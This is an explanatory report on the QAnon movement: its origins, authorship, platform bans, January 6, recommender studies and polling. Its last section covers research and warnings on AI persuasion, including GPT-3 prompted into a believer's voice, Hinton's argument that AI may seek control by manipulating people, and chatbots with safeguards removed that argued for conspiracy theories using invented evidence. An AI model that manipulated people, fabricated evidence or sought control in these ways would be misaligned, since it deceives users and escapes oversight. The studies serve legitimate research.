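# QAnon as a precedent for AI-amplified conspiracy movements and persuasion

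## The QAnon movement, from 4chan to the Capitol and after

QAnon is an American conspiracy movement that grew out of anonymous posts in October 2017 on 4chan, an imageboard where users post text and pictures, mostly without names. The author signed as "Q" and posed as an official with access to secrets. QAnon's followers believe that a cabal of Satan-worshipping child abusers controls the US government, the news media and Hollywood, and that Donald Trump is secretly fighting it. By 2020, QAnon groups and pages on Facebook had millions of members and followers. On January 6, 2021, some believers joined the attack on the US Capitol.

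Writers on artificial intelligence cite QAnon when they try to judge what persuasive AI might do. It can serve as a baseline because people wrote and interpreted the posts and did most of the promotion, while software mainly sorted what each user saw.

### Beliefs and roots

In the followers' account, the secret war ends in "the Storm", when the military arrests thousands of the cabal's members and sends them to tribunals, prison or execution. Most of these ideas were on 4chan before Q began posting. The nearest source is Pizzagate, a theory from 2016. That year WikiLeaks published the stolen emails of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and forum users decided that mentions of food in them were code for child abuse. They decided the abuse took place at a Washington pizza restaurant, and in December 2016 a man who believed them fired a rifle inside it. Q's first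 post opened with "HRC extradition", using Clinton's initials. Bellingcat's *The QAnon Timeline* (2021) points out that this idea was recycled from Pizzagate.

QAnon then absorbed older material, including theories about the Kennedy assassination and September 11, and the story that powerful people consume children's blood, which antisemites told about Jews for centuries. In Salon's *The long afterlife of QAnon conspiracy theories haunting American politics*, Matthew Hannah, a scholar of rhetoric, calls the result a "conspiracy smoothie," a phrase he borrows from Naomi Klein.

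Q was not the first anonymous "insider" on 4chan. Posters such as FBIAnon and CIAAnon had been offering fake secrets since 2016. According to an NBC News investigation, summarized in the Social Science Research Council's *How Three Conspiracy Theorists Took 'Q' and Sparked Qanon*, Q was unremarkable among them until November 2017. Then two 4chan moderators, Coleman Rogers and Paul Furber, contacted the YouTuber Tracy Diaz, and the three began promoting Q to people who would never have visited 4chan. Q's early growth therefore owed at least as much to promotion as to the content of the posts.

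### From a drop to a failed prophecy

Followers call Q's posts "drops", the hints in them "crumbs", and the people who assemble crumbs into a story "bakers". The *Columbia Journalism Review* describes the drops as obscure by design, with strings of letters and numbers, vague references to politicians, and open-ended questions. Marwick and Partin (2020) similarly observe in *The Construction of Alternative Facts* that Q writes as if asking an audience to interpret the posts.

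Q posted each drop on an imageboard, where threads disappear after a while, and followers copied it to permanent archives. *No Calm in The Storm* (2021) counted 29 websites that stored drops and another 196 that offered QAnon news and research. Bakers argued over what each drop meant, and influencers then turned the favored reading into YouTube videos, Facebook posts, Twitter threads and Reddit discussions. Most believers encountered Q through the archives, bakers or influencers, and never visited the imageboard.

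The first drop came on October 28, 2017. Someone on 4chan's politics board announced that day that Clinton would be arrested on the morning of Monday, October 30. VICE News' *QAnon Is 4 Years Old* (2021) attributes this message and Q's follow-up to one user. Bellingcat's *The Making of QAnon* (2021) describes a user coming across the announcement, which would make Q someone replying to a stranger. Q added that several countries had agreed to extradite Clinton if she ran, that border officials would flag her passport just after midnight on the 30th, and that there would be riots, with the National Guard on the streets. Q suggested that readers test this by finding a member of the Guard and asking whether they had orders for that day.

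A few hours later Q wrote that Clinton was detained but not yet arrested, and mentioned her aide Huma Abedin, the financier George Soros and "Operation Mockingbird". Readers treated each name as a lead. Mockingbird is an alleged CIA scheme to manipulate the news media, so readers could take the reference as an explanation, in advance, of why no newspaper would report the arrest.

Nobody arrested Clinton that Monday, or Podesta on November 3, the date Q had named for his arrest. Followers kept believing Q. One popular explanation was that the arrests had happened in secret and that Clinton was wearing an ankle monitor in public. Others looked for new signs, and when Trump drank from a water bottle during a speech that November, they took it as a signal that the mass arrests were close. Q eventually excused all the failed predictions by writing that "disinformation is necessary", meaning that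 the false dates were there to mislead the cabal. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky calls this quality "self-sealing", because believers treat evidence against the theory as evidence for it.

Marwick and Partin found in *Constructing Alternative Facts* that participants in the decoding proposed new connections and rejected those that contradicted what the community already accepted. Believers felt they were doing research, and in a sense they were, but they used peer review to discard disconfirming results.

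The drops themselves read as fairly mild. *The Gospel According to Q* (Papasavva, Aliapoulios et al., 2021) analyzed about 3,700 of them with Perspective, Google software that scores text from 0 to 1 for qualities such as hostility. The median score for severe toxicity was 0.04, against 0.19 for posts on 4chan's politics board. Nearly all the drops (99%) scored above 0.5 for incoherence. The researchers conclude that the calls for violence came from followers' interpretations and from people with an interest in weaponizing them. However, the software's threat score looks for direct threats to harm someone, so it can miss a promise of military tribunals.

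### Who wrote the drops

Imageboards have no user accounts. To show that a series of posts comes from one source, a user types a password and the site prints a scrambled version of it, a "tripcode", beside each post. Anyone who learns the password can therefore post as Q.

Before the end of 2017, Q left 4chan, saying it had been infiltrated, and moved to 8chan, a more permissive rival that Jim Watkins owned and his son Ron administered. In March 2018, people cracked several of Q's passwords, and posters using two different tripcodes argued publicly over which was the real Q. Papasavva and colleagues found 299 posts under Q's tripcodes that were missing from all six major archives, 247 of them from that month. By leaving these posts out, the operators of these fan websites had in effect decided which Q was authentic. When someone published the cracked passwords in August 2018, posts under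 the old tripcodes stopped and posts under a new one began.

8chan went offline in August 2019, after a gunman who killed 23 people in El Paso had posted his manifesto there. Q stopped posting until the site returned as 8kun in November. The silence is consistent with the suspicion that Q was close to the site's owners, but also with Q being an outsider who had no way to prove his identity anywhere else.

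Researchers have tried to determine who wrote Q's posts using stylometry, which identifies authors by writing habits they barely control. Papasavva and colleagues compared posts under the five most-used tripcodes on length, punctuation, digits, special characters and vocabulary. The tripcode Q adopted on 8kun differed significantly from the other four on every measure. But they did not account for how one writer's style might change over time, and they did not identify anyone as the author.

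In *Who could be behind QAnon?*, Cafiero and Camps (2023) named likely authors of the drops. They collected writing by 13 candidates, including Trump, the former general Michael Flynn, Furber and both Watkinses, and trained a classifier on features such as three-character sequences, with an overall accuracy of over 97%. They then ran it on 1,000-word sections of the drops in date order, each starting 200 words after the last, and recorded which candidate's writing matched best. From the move to 8chan onward, the best match was mostly Ron Watkins.

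For the earlier 4chan period, the attribution depended on the training data. Furber was by far the strongest match when the program was trained on a large collection of texts, but he wasn't a match at all with a smaller, more controlled one. The large collection included Furber's own book about Q. Without it, the program recognized him mainly by swearing and racist insults, which is why Cafiero and Camps trust the larger analysis more. That seems reasonable, but a book about Q is also where an admirer is most likely to have picked up Q's style, even after the researchers had removed the quotations.

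Star-Advertiser's *Who is behind QAnon?* reports that two teams of forensic linguists attributed the lead role in the early drops to Furber. Most people who track Q also think Q had at least two authors, and Bellingcat's *How Q's 'Lost Drops' Undermine the QAnon Myth* (2021) dates the first author's posts from October 28, 2017, to January 4, 2018. But one examination of Q's photographs found that they were all taken with the same camera and mostly in one Asian time zone, which suggests a single author. Furber and Watkins deny writing as Q. A classifier can only match text to the candidates it is given, so it will still find a closest match if the true author isn't among the 13.

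There is good evidence that more than one person wrote Q's posts, and fairly strong evidence that Ron Watkins was the later author. The evidence that Paul Furber was the earlier one is weaker, and neither man was a government insider.

### What the platform bans did

Reddit acted first, closing r/CBTS_Stream, the forum that Q's early promoters had set up, in March 2018 for inciting violence. Papasavva and colleagues show that r/greatawakening, a sister forum that had been nearly empty, overtook the closed forum's volume within seven weeks. By September it had reached twice the closed forum's peak, and Reddit banned it as well. QAnon activity on Reddit then almost vanished, and the only related forum that stayed regularly active was one devoted to debunking. Part of the community turned up on Voat, a smaller imitation of Reddit.

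The largest platforms did not act against QAnon until 2020, when it had already spread well beyond 4chan. *The Genesis of a Conspiracy Theory* (2020), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, links spikes in discussion to events such as the first appearance of Q followers at Trump rallies in August 2018 and Jeffrey Epstein's death a year later. QAnon activity on Facebook nearly tripled during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Twitter began mass removals in July 2020. Facebook restricted QAnon groups in August and banned them in October, and YouTube followed with a partial ban. By then, many followers had switched to the slogan "Save the Children", which was harder to police because it was also the name of a real charity. Twitter removed more than 70,000 further accounts in the days after the Capitol attack.

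These later bans did cut the movement's reach. According to Brandeis University's *Code Words and Crumbs*, every Q enthusiast its author followed on Twitter lost their account, and references to Q declined online. Many believers moved to Parler, Gab or Telegram. On Telegram, German-language QAnon messages at one point outnumbered English ones. But the polling group PRRI found that agreement with QAnon's core claims rose after 2021, according to WHYY's *4 years after the Capitol riot, why QAnon hasn't gone away*.

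### January 6

Through 2020, followers expected Trump to win re-election in a landslide and bring on the Storm in his second term. When he lost, the claim that the election had been stolen let them keep believing the prophecy. Ron Watkins helped supply that claim. He announced on election day that he was leaving his post at 8kun, then spent the following weeks presenting himself as an expert on Dominion voting machines, which he said could be used to change votes. One America News, a pro-Trump channel, interviewed him on air, and Trump shared the clip. Sidney Powell, a lawyer trying to overturn the result, filed an affidavit from him in court. Recounts and audits found no such fraud.

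Q had almost stopped posting by then. Mapping Militants, a research project on extremist groups, records no posts between December 8, 2020, and June 24, 2022. The last drop before the attack, 29 days earlier, was a link to a pro-Trump music video. On December 19, eleven days after that drop, Trump tweeted a call for supporters to come to Washington on January 6, so no drop told anyone to go to the Capitol that day. Q's standing advice was to wait, in phrases such as "Trust the plan" and "Enjoy the show". The claim that the election had been stolen and the president's invitation led followers to travel to Washington instead.

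Some of those who went to the Capitol still understood the day through Q. Jacob Chansley, a longtime QAnon promoter who called himself the "Q Shaman", reached the Senate chamber in horns and face paint and took the presiding officer's place on the dais. He pleaded guilty to obstructing an official proceeding and received 41 months in prison. Douglas Jensen, a laborer from Iowa, led the group that chased a police officer, Eugene Goodman, up a staircase. Jensen told the FBI that he had pushed to the front in his Q shirt so that Q would get the credit. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison. According to Brandeis University, other followers online were thrilled to hear reporters describe a "storming" of the Capitol and wondered whether the Storm had come.

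Other people did more of the organizing than QAnon followers did. Members of the Proud Boys, a far-right street-fighting group, were at the front of the first breaches. The Oath Keepers, an anti-government militia, stored guns at a hotel in Virginia. Juries later convicted leaders of both groups of seditious conspiracy. Trump had spent two months telling supporters that he had won, and that morning he told a rally to march on the Capitol and "fight like hell". Republican members of Congress had given the crowd a practical aim by planning to object to the electoral votes. QAnon supplied believers and a story in which mass arrests were righteous, but not the date or the plan.

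### QAnon in 2025 and 2026

New prophecies followed the attack, and they also failed. Followers expected Joe Biden's inauguration to be a trap, then expected Trump to return on March 4, 2021. That November, a crowd gathered in Dallas expecting to see John F. Kennedy Jr., who died in 1999. Q's brief return in 2022 did little to revive the movement. Jacobin's *QAnon Hasn't Disappeared. It's in America's Bloodstream* (February 2025) described a movement that had faded from national conversation while its ideas and networks passed into ordinary politics.

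Trump's second term gave that description some support. On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, he pardoned about 1,500 people charged over January 6, including Chansley and Jensen, and commuted the sentences of 14 others. His FBI director, Kash Patel, had appeared on a QAnon influencer's show before taking the job.

The same administration then faced anger on the far right over files it had not released about Epstein, a financier with powerful friends who died in jail while facing sex-trafficking charges. His was the closest thing QAnon had to a confirmed case. The New Republic's *QAnon Isn't Dead. It Lives in the Heart of the Republican Party* quotes a 2019 FBI bulletin warning that the discovery of real cover-ups could make the movement more dangerous. In July 2025, after weeks of anger over the files, the Justice Department asked a court to unseal grand jury transcripts, as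 Jipson recounts in *How the QAnon movement entered mainstream politics*.

In 2026, official accounts began using QAnon's language openly. In January the Labor Department posted "Patriots are in control" over a picture of Trump, and the White House used the phrase in March. In June the administration promoted its orders on quantum computing with an imitation Q drop and the line "Where we go one, we go quantum", a play on the movement's motto. In October the Pentagon technology chief's account showed Trump seated beneath a giant glowing Q, according to Raw Story's *Pentagon shamed after promoting QAnon imagery in Trump post* (2026).

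How these posts affected believers is unclear. Hannah argues in the Salon essay that the posts invigorated conspiracy theorists, who took them for an official endorsement, and that it hardly matters whether the officials were joking. In *Even QAnon Hates Trump Now*, Sommer (2026) thinks the June campaign was most likely trolling and reports that prominent believers were furious about it. "We're done being treated like shit!" wrote Liz Crokin, one of the movement's earliest promoters. Former representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, once its best-known adherent in Congress, called the posts "Q-slop". Both writers mostly describe people who post a lot, and quiet followers may feel differently.

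Official backing has not been enough to start a successor to QAnon. Trump and his allies have promoted the theory of a "Grand Conspiracy" in which officials plotted for years to destroy him, and the Justice Department has investigated it. Like QAnon, the theory has a secret plot and a huge cast. But in *How Trump's 'Grand Conspiracy' Investigation Failed to Become the New QAnon*, Rothschild wrote in October 2026 that the public had shown little interest, and that Trump's own voters were more concerned about inflation, the war with Iran and the Epstein files.

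The old material still circulates. In *The Battle According to Q*, published in a Catholic magazine in October, Collmer (2026) wrote that the drops' message still holds six years after the last one. That count leaves out the drops from 2022. In late November, an account on X named after Kennedy Jr. announced that a "shadow president" was about to step into the light. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced the text to a post from June 21. The account had copied it word for word, including the line about 13 days being left until July 4.

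## How people were drawn in: platform records, surveys and criminal cases

The best-known evidence on how QAnon spread is "Carol's Journey to QAnon", an internal Facebook study from July 2019. A company researcher invented a user, Carol Smith, to test what an ordinary conservative would be shown by Facebook's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts, pages and groups each user sees. Carol was a 41-year-old mother in North Carolina with strong but not extreme conservative views. The study became public in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and her lawyers passed them to Congress.

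### Carol's first three weeks

The Facebook account "Carol" began by following a few mainstream pages, including Fox News, Sinclair Broadcasting, Donald Trump and Melania Trump, and some groups that made fun of liberals. According to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, the account engaged only with content that Facebook recommended. Within a day, the suggested pages had become polarizing.

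News reports differ on how soon QAnon appeared in the recommendations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection* reports that a QAnon-linked group was suggested by day two, while the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, using material from The New York Times, reports that this happened within a week. Covucci's *'Those things get the highest engagement'* quotes the study itself, in which conspiracy recommendations began "after only 2 days" and a QAnon one took "<1 week". Both reports could be right, but the quoted text confirms the two-day figure only for conspiracy recommendations in general.

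Carol did not join the QAnon group, because the researcher had decided that she wasn't drawn to conspiracy theories. Even so, after a week her feed had filled with conspiratorial and graphic posts, including some that revived the lie about Barack Obama's birthplace and others that linked the Clintons to the murder of a former Arkansas state senator. After three weeks the researcher described the feed as a "constant flow of misleading, polarizing and low-quality content".

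Facebook's method of ranking posts is probably part of the explanation. From 2018 it scored posts by the responses they provoked. In an early version, a like earned a post one point, an angry reaction or a reshare earned five, and a comment earned fifteen. Even a comment complaining about a post counted as engagement, so the software showed the user more posts like it. Facebook later cut the value of an angry reaction to 1.5 points and, in September 2020, to zero.

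Facebook replied to NBC News that this was "a study of a hypothetical user", as The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021) recounts. But it told CBS News that the study was "a perfect example" of research that improves its systems and had helped inform the decision to remove QAnon. The company banned QAnon groups 15 months after the study.

The "hypothetical user" objection is partly right. A test account that accepts recommendations, as Carol did, can show what Facebook would recommend to a very compliant person. But the account has no beliefs to change, so it can't show whether a real person like Carol would have been persuaded, bored or disgusted. The researcher also had no comparison account that ignored the recommendations and found its own pages, so it's hard to know how much of the drift came from the software and how much from the partisan pages and political humor Carol started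 with. Still, Facebook recommended QAnon to the account within a week, though it had never looked for it.

### Millions of members

In August 2020 a Facebook employee gave NBC News the preliminary results of an internal investigation that had found thousands of QAnon groups and pages. The ten largest groups had more than a million members combined, and all the groups and pages together had more than three million members and followers. Outsiders could not have made this count because most of the groups were private, according to NBC News' *QAnon groups have millions of members on Facebook, documents show*.

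The three million figure is a count of memberships, so someone who joined six groups is counted six times. MediaPost's *Facebook Hotbed For QAnon Conspiracy Theories* (2020) includes NBC's caveat that the overlap between groups was unclear. Facebook had also sold 185 ads that praised or supported QAnon. They brought in about $12,000, but users saw them roughly four million times in 30 days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook investigation reveals QAnon groups have millions of members* (2020).

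Membership of ten large public QAnon groups rose by nearly 600% between March and July 2020, according to an analysis by Storyful, a social media research firm, cited by PolitiFact. *The Information Ecosystem of Conspiracy Theory* (2022) identified 2,813 public pages and groups that repeatedly posted QAnon slogans between November 2017 and November 2020. Facebook delivered their 117,553 QAnon posts more than 3.1 billion times, all to the timelines of people who already followed the page or group. Many of those deliveries must have gone unread.

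Critics take these totals and Carol's story together as proof that algorithms radicalize people. They argue that the software recommended QAnon to users who hadn't asked for it, and that the groups then grew by millions. One Facebook employee who left in 2020 wrote that the company had known for over a year that its recommendations could lead users to conspiracy groups very quickly. Renée DiResta, a security researcher outside the company, had already warned of this in 2018, when she told BuzzFeed that "the groups recommendation engine is a conspiracy correlation index", meaning that it had detected which conspiracy theories attract the same people and was connecting those people with one another.

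There is also some evidence from real users. The Markup, a news organization, recorded what Facebook showed to a nationwide panel and reported the results in *Facebook said it would stop pushing users to join partisan political groups* (2021). Almost a quarter of the 100 groups that Facebook suggested most to Trump voters on the panel were political, as were half of the top ten. Some contained conspiracy theories and calls for violence against officials. Facebook had promised to stop recommending political groups, and blamed technical faults. When The Markup found that Facebook was still recommending them six months later, the company said they made up at most 0.2% of all the groups recommended to the panel.

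But people also recruited others to QAnon groups directly. According to VICE's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon*, one member sent over 377,000 group invitations in less than five months, or about 2,500 a day. Before the 2020 election, Facebook limited users to 100 invitations a day, then dropped the limit because it was slowing the growth of groups. That design decision had obvious consequences for QAnon but little to do with recommendations. The membership figures can't show whether people joined by accepting a suggestion, accepting an invitation, or searching for QAnon after hearing about it elsewhere.

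### What people would have watched anyway

To show that a recommender system changes what people consume, researchers need to know what the same people would have chosen without it. The clearest tests of whether this happens are still studies of YouTube, which critics had accused most strongly of leading viewers into "rabbit holes" of ever more extreme videos. These studies are dated, since they describe the platform as it was from 2020 to 2023.

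*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) added the comparison account that the Carol test lacked. The researchers took the viewing histories of 125 real users, deliberately oversampling people who watched a lot of far-right material. For each user, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube would treat them as the same person. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real user had chosen. The others followed a rule, such as always playing the "up next" video or picking at random from the homepage.

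The rule-following accounts ended up with less partisan videos than the real user did. If the algorithm were pulling people toward extremes, their videos should have been more partisan. The gap was small for centrists and widest for the heaviest far-right viewers, who were choosing more extreme videos than YouTube was offering them. In a separate test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage.

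In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) tracked 1,181 Americans, with their consent, from July to December 2020. A browser extension recorded the videos they watched and the ones YouTube recommended. Only 6% watched anything from a channel that experts had labeled extremist, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. These viewers had mostly scored high on hostility toward women and racial resentment in a survey two years earlier. About half of the views came through links from outside YouTube.

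Chen and colleagues also defined "rabbit hole" strictly, as following a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel than the one being watched, without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits and to 3% of participants. If the sample resembles the country, that 3% represents several million adults in five months, though most of them landed on a channel in the milder of the study's two categories.

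Both studies have the same large gap on QAnon. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 and said the change had cut viewing of "borderline" videos through recommendations by at least half. Q's first promoters had been building an audience since late 2017 under the earlier system, which nobody can now recreate to test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the most susceptible viewers may have adopted extreme beliefs before 2019, in which case a study in 2020 would find them already subscribed and apparently choosing for themselves. Neither study examined QAnon channels specifically or covered Facebook's group suggestions. The results make it hard to believe that recommendations were steadily pushing ordinary viewers toward extremism after 2019, but they are weak evidence about how QAnon started.

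### Changing the feed

A more direct method is to alter real people's feeds and see whether their opinions change. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with a chronological one. The switch had no detectable effect on their political attitudes, and for some years this result was the strongest evidence against the critics.

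A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that switching the algorithm off, as the Meta team did, was the wrong test. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Like the Meta team, they found no effect from switching the algorithm off. But when people who had been using the chronological feed were switched to the algorithmic one, their opinions moved to the right. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Their party loyalty and feelings about the other party did not measurably change.

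The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after it was turned off. The same could apply to Facebook groups. Someone who joined a QAnon group in 2019 because Facebook suggested it would still have been a member in 2020 even if the suggestions had stopped, so an experiment that began in 2020 would have missed the effect.

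In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the content of the feed, not the rest of the algorithm. They had 1,256 X users install an extension that reordered the posts in their feeds for a week in the summer of 2024. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce text, identified posts expressing several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic opinion. Some users saw about 91% fewer of these posts than a control group, and others saw 23% more.

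Users who saw fewer hostile posts warmed to the opposing party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more cooled by 2.5 degrees. The researchers equate this with about three years of the national trend. The shift is small for one person, and its margin of error extends nearly to no effect, but it is quite large for a single week. Users who saw more hostile posts also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling, though not in the survey afterward.

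Feed ranking can therefore shift political opinions and feelings a little. Neither team that studied X asked about conspiracy theories, and feeling a couple of degrees colder toward Democrats is a much smaller change than coming to believe that they drink children's blood. The evidence fits a modest version of the critics' claim, that Facebook's software introduced many people to QAnon and helped them find each other, but it doesn't show that the software persuaded them.

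### How many believed

Estimates of how many Americans believed in QAnon depend heavily on how pollsters asked. The highest come from PRRI, which asks people whether they agree with three statements, none of which mentions Q or QAnon.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed, March 2021 | Agreed, March 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satan-worshipping pedophiles control government, media and finance, and run a global child sex trafficking ring | 15% | 18% |
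| A storm will soon sweep away the elites and restore the rightful leaders | 20% | 27% |
| True patriots may have to use violence to save the country | 15% | 19% |
| Counted as QAnon believers on the combined scale | 14% | 18% |

PRRI adds up each person's answers and uses the total to classify them as a believer, doubter or rejecter, as *Understanding QAnon's Connection to American Politics, Religion, and Media Consumption* explains. PRRI's *QAnon Beliefs Have Increased Since 2021* reports that the share of rejecters fell from 40% to 30% in the year it covers. The usual figure for believers in 2023, 23%, is easy to confuse with the share who agreed with the violence statement alone that September, which was also 23%. Agreement with that statement had fallen to 17% by 2025, according to PRRI (2025).

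Polls that name QAnon find far less support. *Who Supports QAnon?*, by Adam Enders, Joseph Uscinski and colleagues, used surveys from 2018 to 2020 and found that support was small and wasn't growing, even as press coverage soared.

One reason for the difference is that people can agree with PRRI's statements without having any connection to QAnon. In 2021, 14% of Democrats and 25% of Black Protestants agreed that a storm was coming, but presumably few of them were waiting for Trump to arrest the cabal. Some probably had the Last Judgment in mind, or just disliked elites. Republicans' agreement with the violence statement seems to vary with who holds the White House, since it was between 27% and 35% while Biden was president and 22% in 2025. PRRI recognizes that people tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out, but argues that this is less of a problem with such extreme statements.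 That argument is fair for the statement about Satan-worshipping pedophiles but weaker for the one about the storm.

Asking about QAnon by name, by contrast, can miss believers. Some people who had absorbed the whole story from Facebook or a relative would not have known what it was called. Others rejected the label, and in October 2020 Q told followers that there was no "QAnon", only Q and the "Anons". PRRI's numbers are best read as estimates of how far ideas like QAnon's had spread, and the lower numbers from surveys that used the name as estimates of how many people would accept the label. The rise from 14% to 18% in PRRI's surveys is probably real, but agreement changed mostly on the vaguest statement.

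PRRI's data also suggest that far-right television, which has nothing to do with algorithms, was a source of belief. People who most trusted far-right channels such as One America News were nearly nine times as likely to be believers as those who most trusted the broadcast networks, even after PRRI accounted for party and ideology. Some of them surely chose those channels because they already believed. Believers were not especially isolated. They named an average of 4.1 people with whom they discussed important matters, compared with 4.4 for rejecters, although 12% of believers named nobody, compared with 7% of rejecters.

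### Who acted

Far fewer people acted on QAnon beliefs than held them. START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, has made the fullest count. By September 2021 it had identified 101 QAnon offenders in the United States, 61 of whom took part in the attack on the Capitol. By then, federal prosecutors had charged more than 600 people over the attack, so QAnon followers were about a tenth of the defendants.

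That is a smaller share than the 14% of the whole population that PRRI classed as believers six months earlier. The comparison is rough, because START needed public evidence of a person's belief, such as court records or social media posts, and must have missed some followers. It still suggests that most people who agree with QAnon's claims in a survey do not act on them. Fourteen percent of American adults is about 36 million people. Even if only one in ten of them was a committed follower, 101 offenders would be fewer than 30 in every million committed followers.

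START reported that 68% of the 32 offenders outside the Capitol cases had documented mental health concerns. This is its most misquoted figure, and some accounts wrongly apply it to the Capitol rioters. The error matters because the rioters acted in a crowd that the president had summoned, while the other offenders usually acted without one. A "concern" in public records is also a broader category than a diagnosis.

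Michael Jensen and Sheehan Kane, who worked on the START data, later found in *QAnon-inspired violence in the United States* that much of this violence was against relatives or other people the offenders knew, which is unusual for extremists with a political cause. QAnon's central story is about children in danger, and some followers applied it to their own children. Cynthia Abcug, a Colorado mother who had lost custody of her son, planned with other believers to take him from his foster home by force, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of conspiracy to commit kidnapping. In August 2021 Matthew Taylor Coleman, a surfing instructor from California, told the FBI that he had killed his two small children because they had inherited serpent DNA from their mother. He said he had learned this from QAnon and Illuminati conspiracy theories.

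## Warnings about AI persuasion and the experiments that test them

People wrote the QAnon posts, and Facebook's recommender system selected which ones users saw. Since 2020, writers on AI have cited QAnon and the Capitol attack in warnings about software that could write such posts or persuade people to believe them.

### The warnings

The earliest warning came before the Capitol attack. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) tested GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI had developed that year. They first asked it a list of questions about QAnon with no sample answers in the prompt, and it answered neutrally, writing that there was no evidence that Q was a military intelligence official. They then put three sample questions, with answers in a believer's voice, before the same list. This time GPT-3 answered that Q was a high-level government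 insider exposing the "Deep State" and that the Rothschilds were using vaccines to sterilize people.

GPT-2 needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training before it could write convincing extremist manifestos, and afterward everything it wrote sounded like a manifesto. GPT-3 could write them when prompted with a few lines of text, which took no technical skill. McGuffie and Newhouse feared that extremists would use such models to fill forums with invented members, so that newcomers would find what looked like a large and welcoming movement.

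Their argument assumes that generated text resembling a believer's writing will affect readers in the same way. They recommended a survey to test this, but didn't show the output to any readers. It also matters whether extremists lack text, and QAnon's followers never did. A crowd of fake supporters might help a movement more than extra text would, but the GPT-3 test couldn't measure that either.

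In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* (2023), the historian Yuval Noah Harari noted that, as far as anyone knew, people had written all of QAnon's drops and bots had only helped to spread them. He predicted that cults might soon revere texts written by a machine.

This assumes that it matters a great deal who or what writes a movement's texts, and QAnon is weak evidence for that. Followers and promoters supplied most of the drops' meaning. A chatbot could easily have written equally cryptic posts, but without Q's promoters they would probably have had as little success as those of the other anonymous "insiders" on 4chan.

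Harari's stronger argument is that AI could form intimate relationships with millions of people and use their attachment to change their opinions. His example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after publicly claiming that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. But Lemoine is one person, and his new belief was about the chatbot, not politics.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, warned about AI manipulation in May 2023, just after leaving Google. He told the PBS NewsHour that by manipulating people "you can invade a building in Washington without ever going there yourself" (transcript from Bennett and Cuevas). He was alluding to January 6 and did not mention QAnon. He then asked viewers to imagine something much better at manipulation than any current politician, so he was presumably thinking of Trump, not Q.

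Hinton argues that an AI with a harmless goal may seek more control if it can set its own subgoals, because control helps with almost any goal. He adds that the AI knows a lot about manipulating people because it has read Machiavelli and every novel. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports that Hinton made the same point at a conference that week, saying that machines that can't pull levers "can certainly get us to pull levers".

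The argument relies on three assumptions: AI will seek control, greater intelligence will make it a better manipulator, and words are enough to gain control. January 6 supports only the third, and only in part. Trump never entered the Capitol that day, but he was the president and millions of people already trusted him, whereas a chatbot starts with neither the office nor that trust.

All of these writers assume that software can talk people into false beliefs. The best evidence on whether it can comes from a series of experiments originally designed to talk people out of them.

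### DebunkBot

For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The LLM GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, or about eight minutes, responding to the evidence each person had given. A control group talked with the same model about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs are better.

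On a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), the argument lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, a drop of roughly 20%. The effect had not faded when the researchers rechecked the first group two months later. The chatbot became known as DebunkBot.

DebunkBot relied mainly on facts, which would be useless if conspiracy theories satisfied a need for certainty or control, as many psychologists had thought. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of its 128 sampled claims as true. The chatbot reduced belief even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, but only by about 6 points on average. The researchers had not tested anyone active in a conspiracy group, and they doubted that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to one. They also left open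 whether an AI would be as persuasive when arguing for a falsehood.

### Arguing for the conspiracy

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) examined that question in four studies with 3,996 Americans. They call arguing for a conspiracy theory "bunking".

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained what they found convincing and what they doubted. An LLM condensed this into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. In every study except the third, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. Participants typically sent four or five messages over five to ten minutes, then rated the sentence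 again.

Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards. Belief started at about 55. It rose by an average of 13.6 points after bunking and fell by 12.1 after debunking, a difference that could be due to chance. Debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for bunking. But participants thought the bunking chatbot had better arguments and gave them more new information, and they found it less adversarial, since it was agreeing with a suspicion they already half held.

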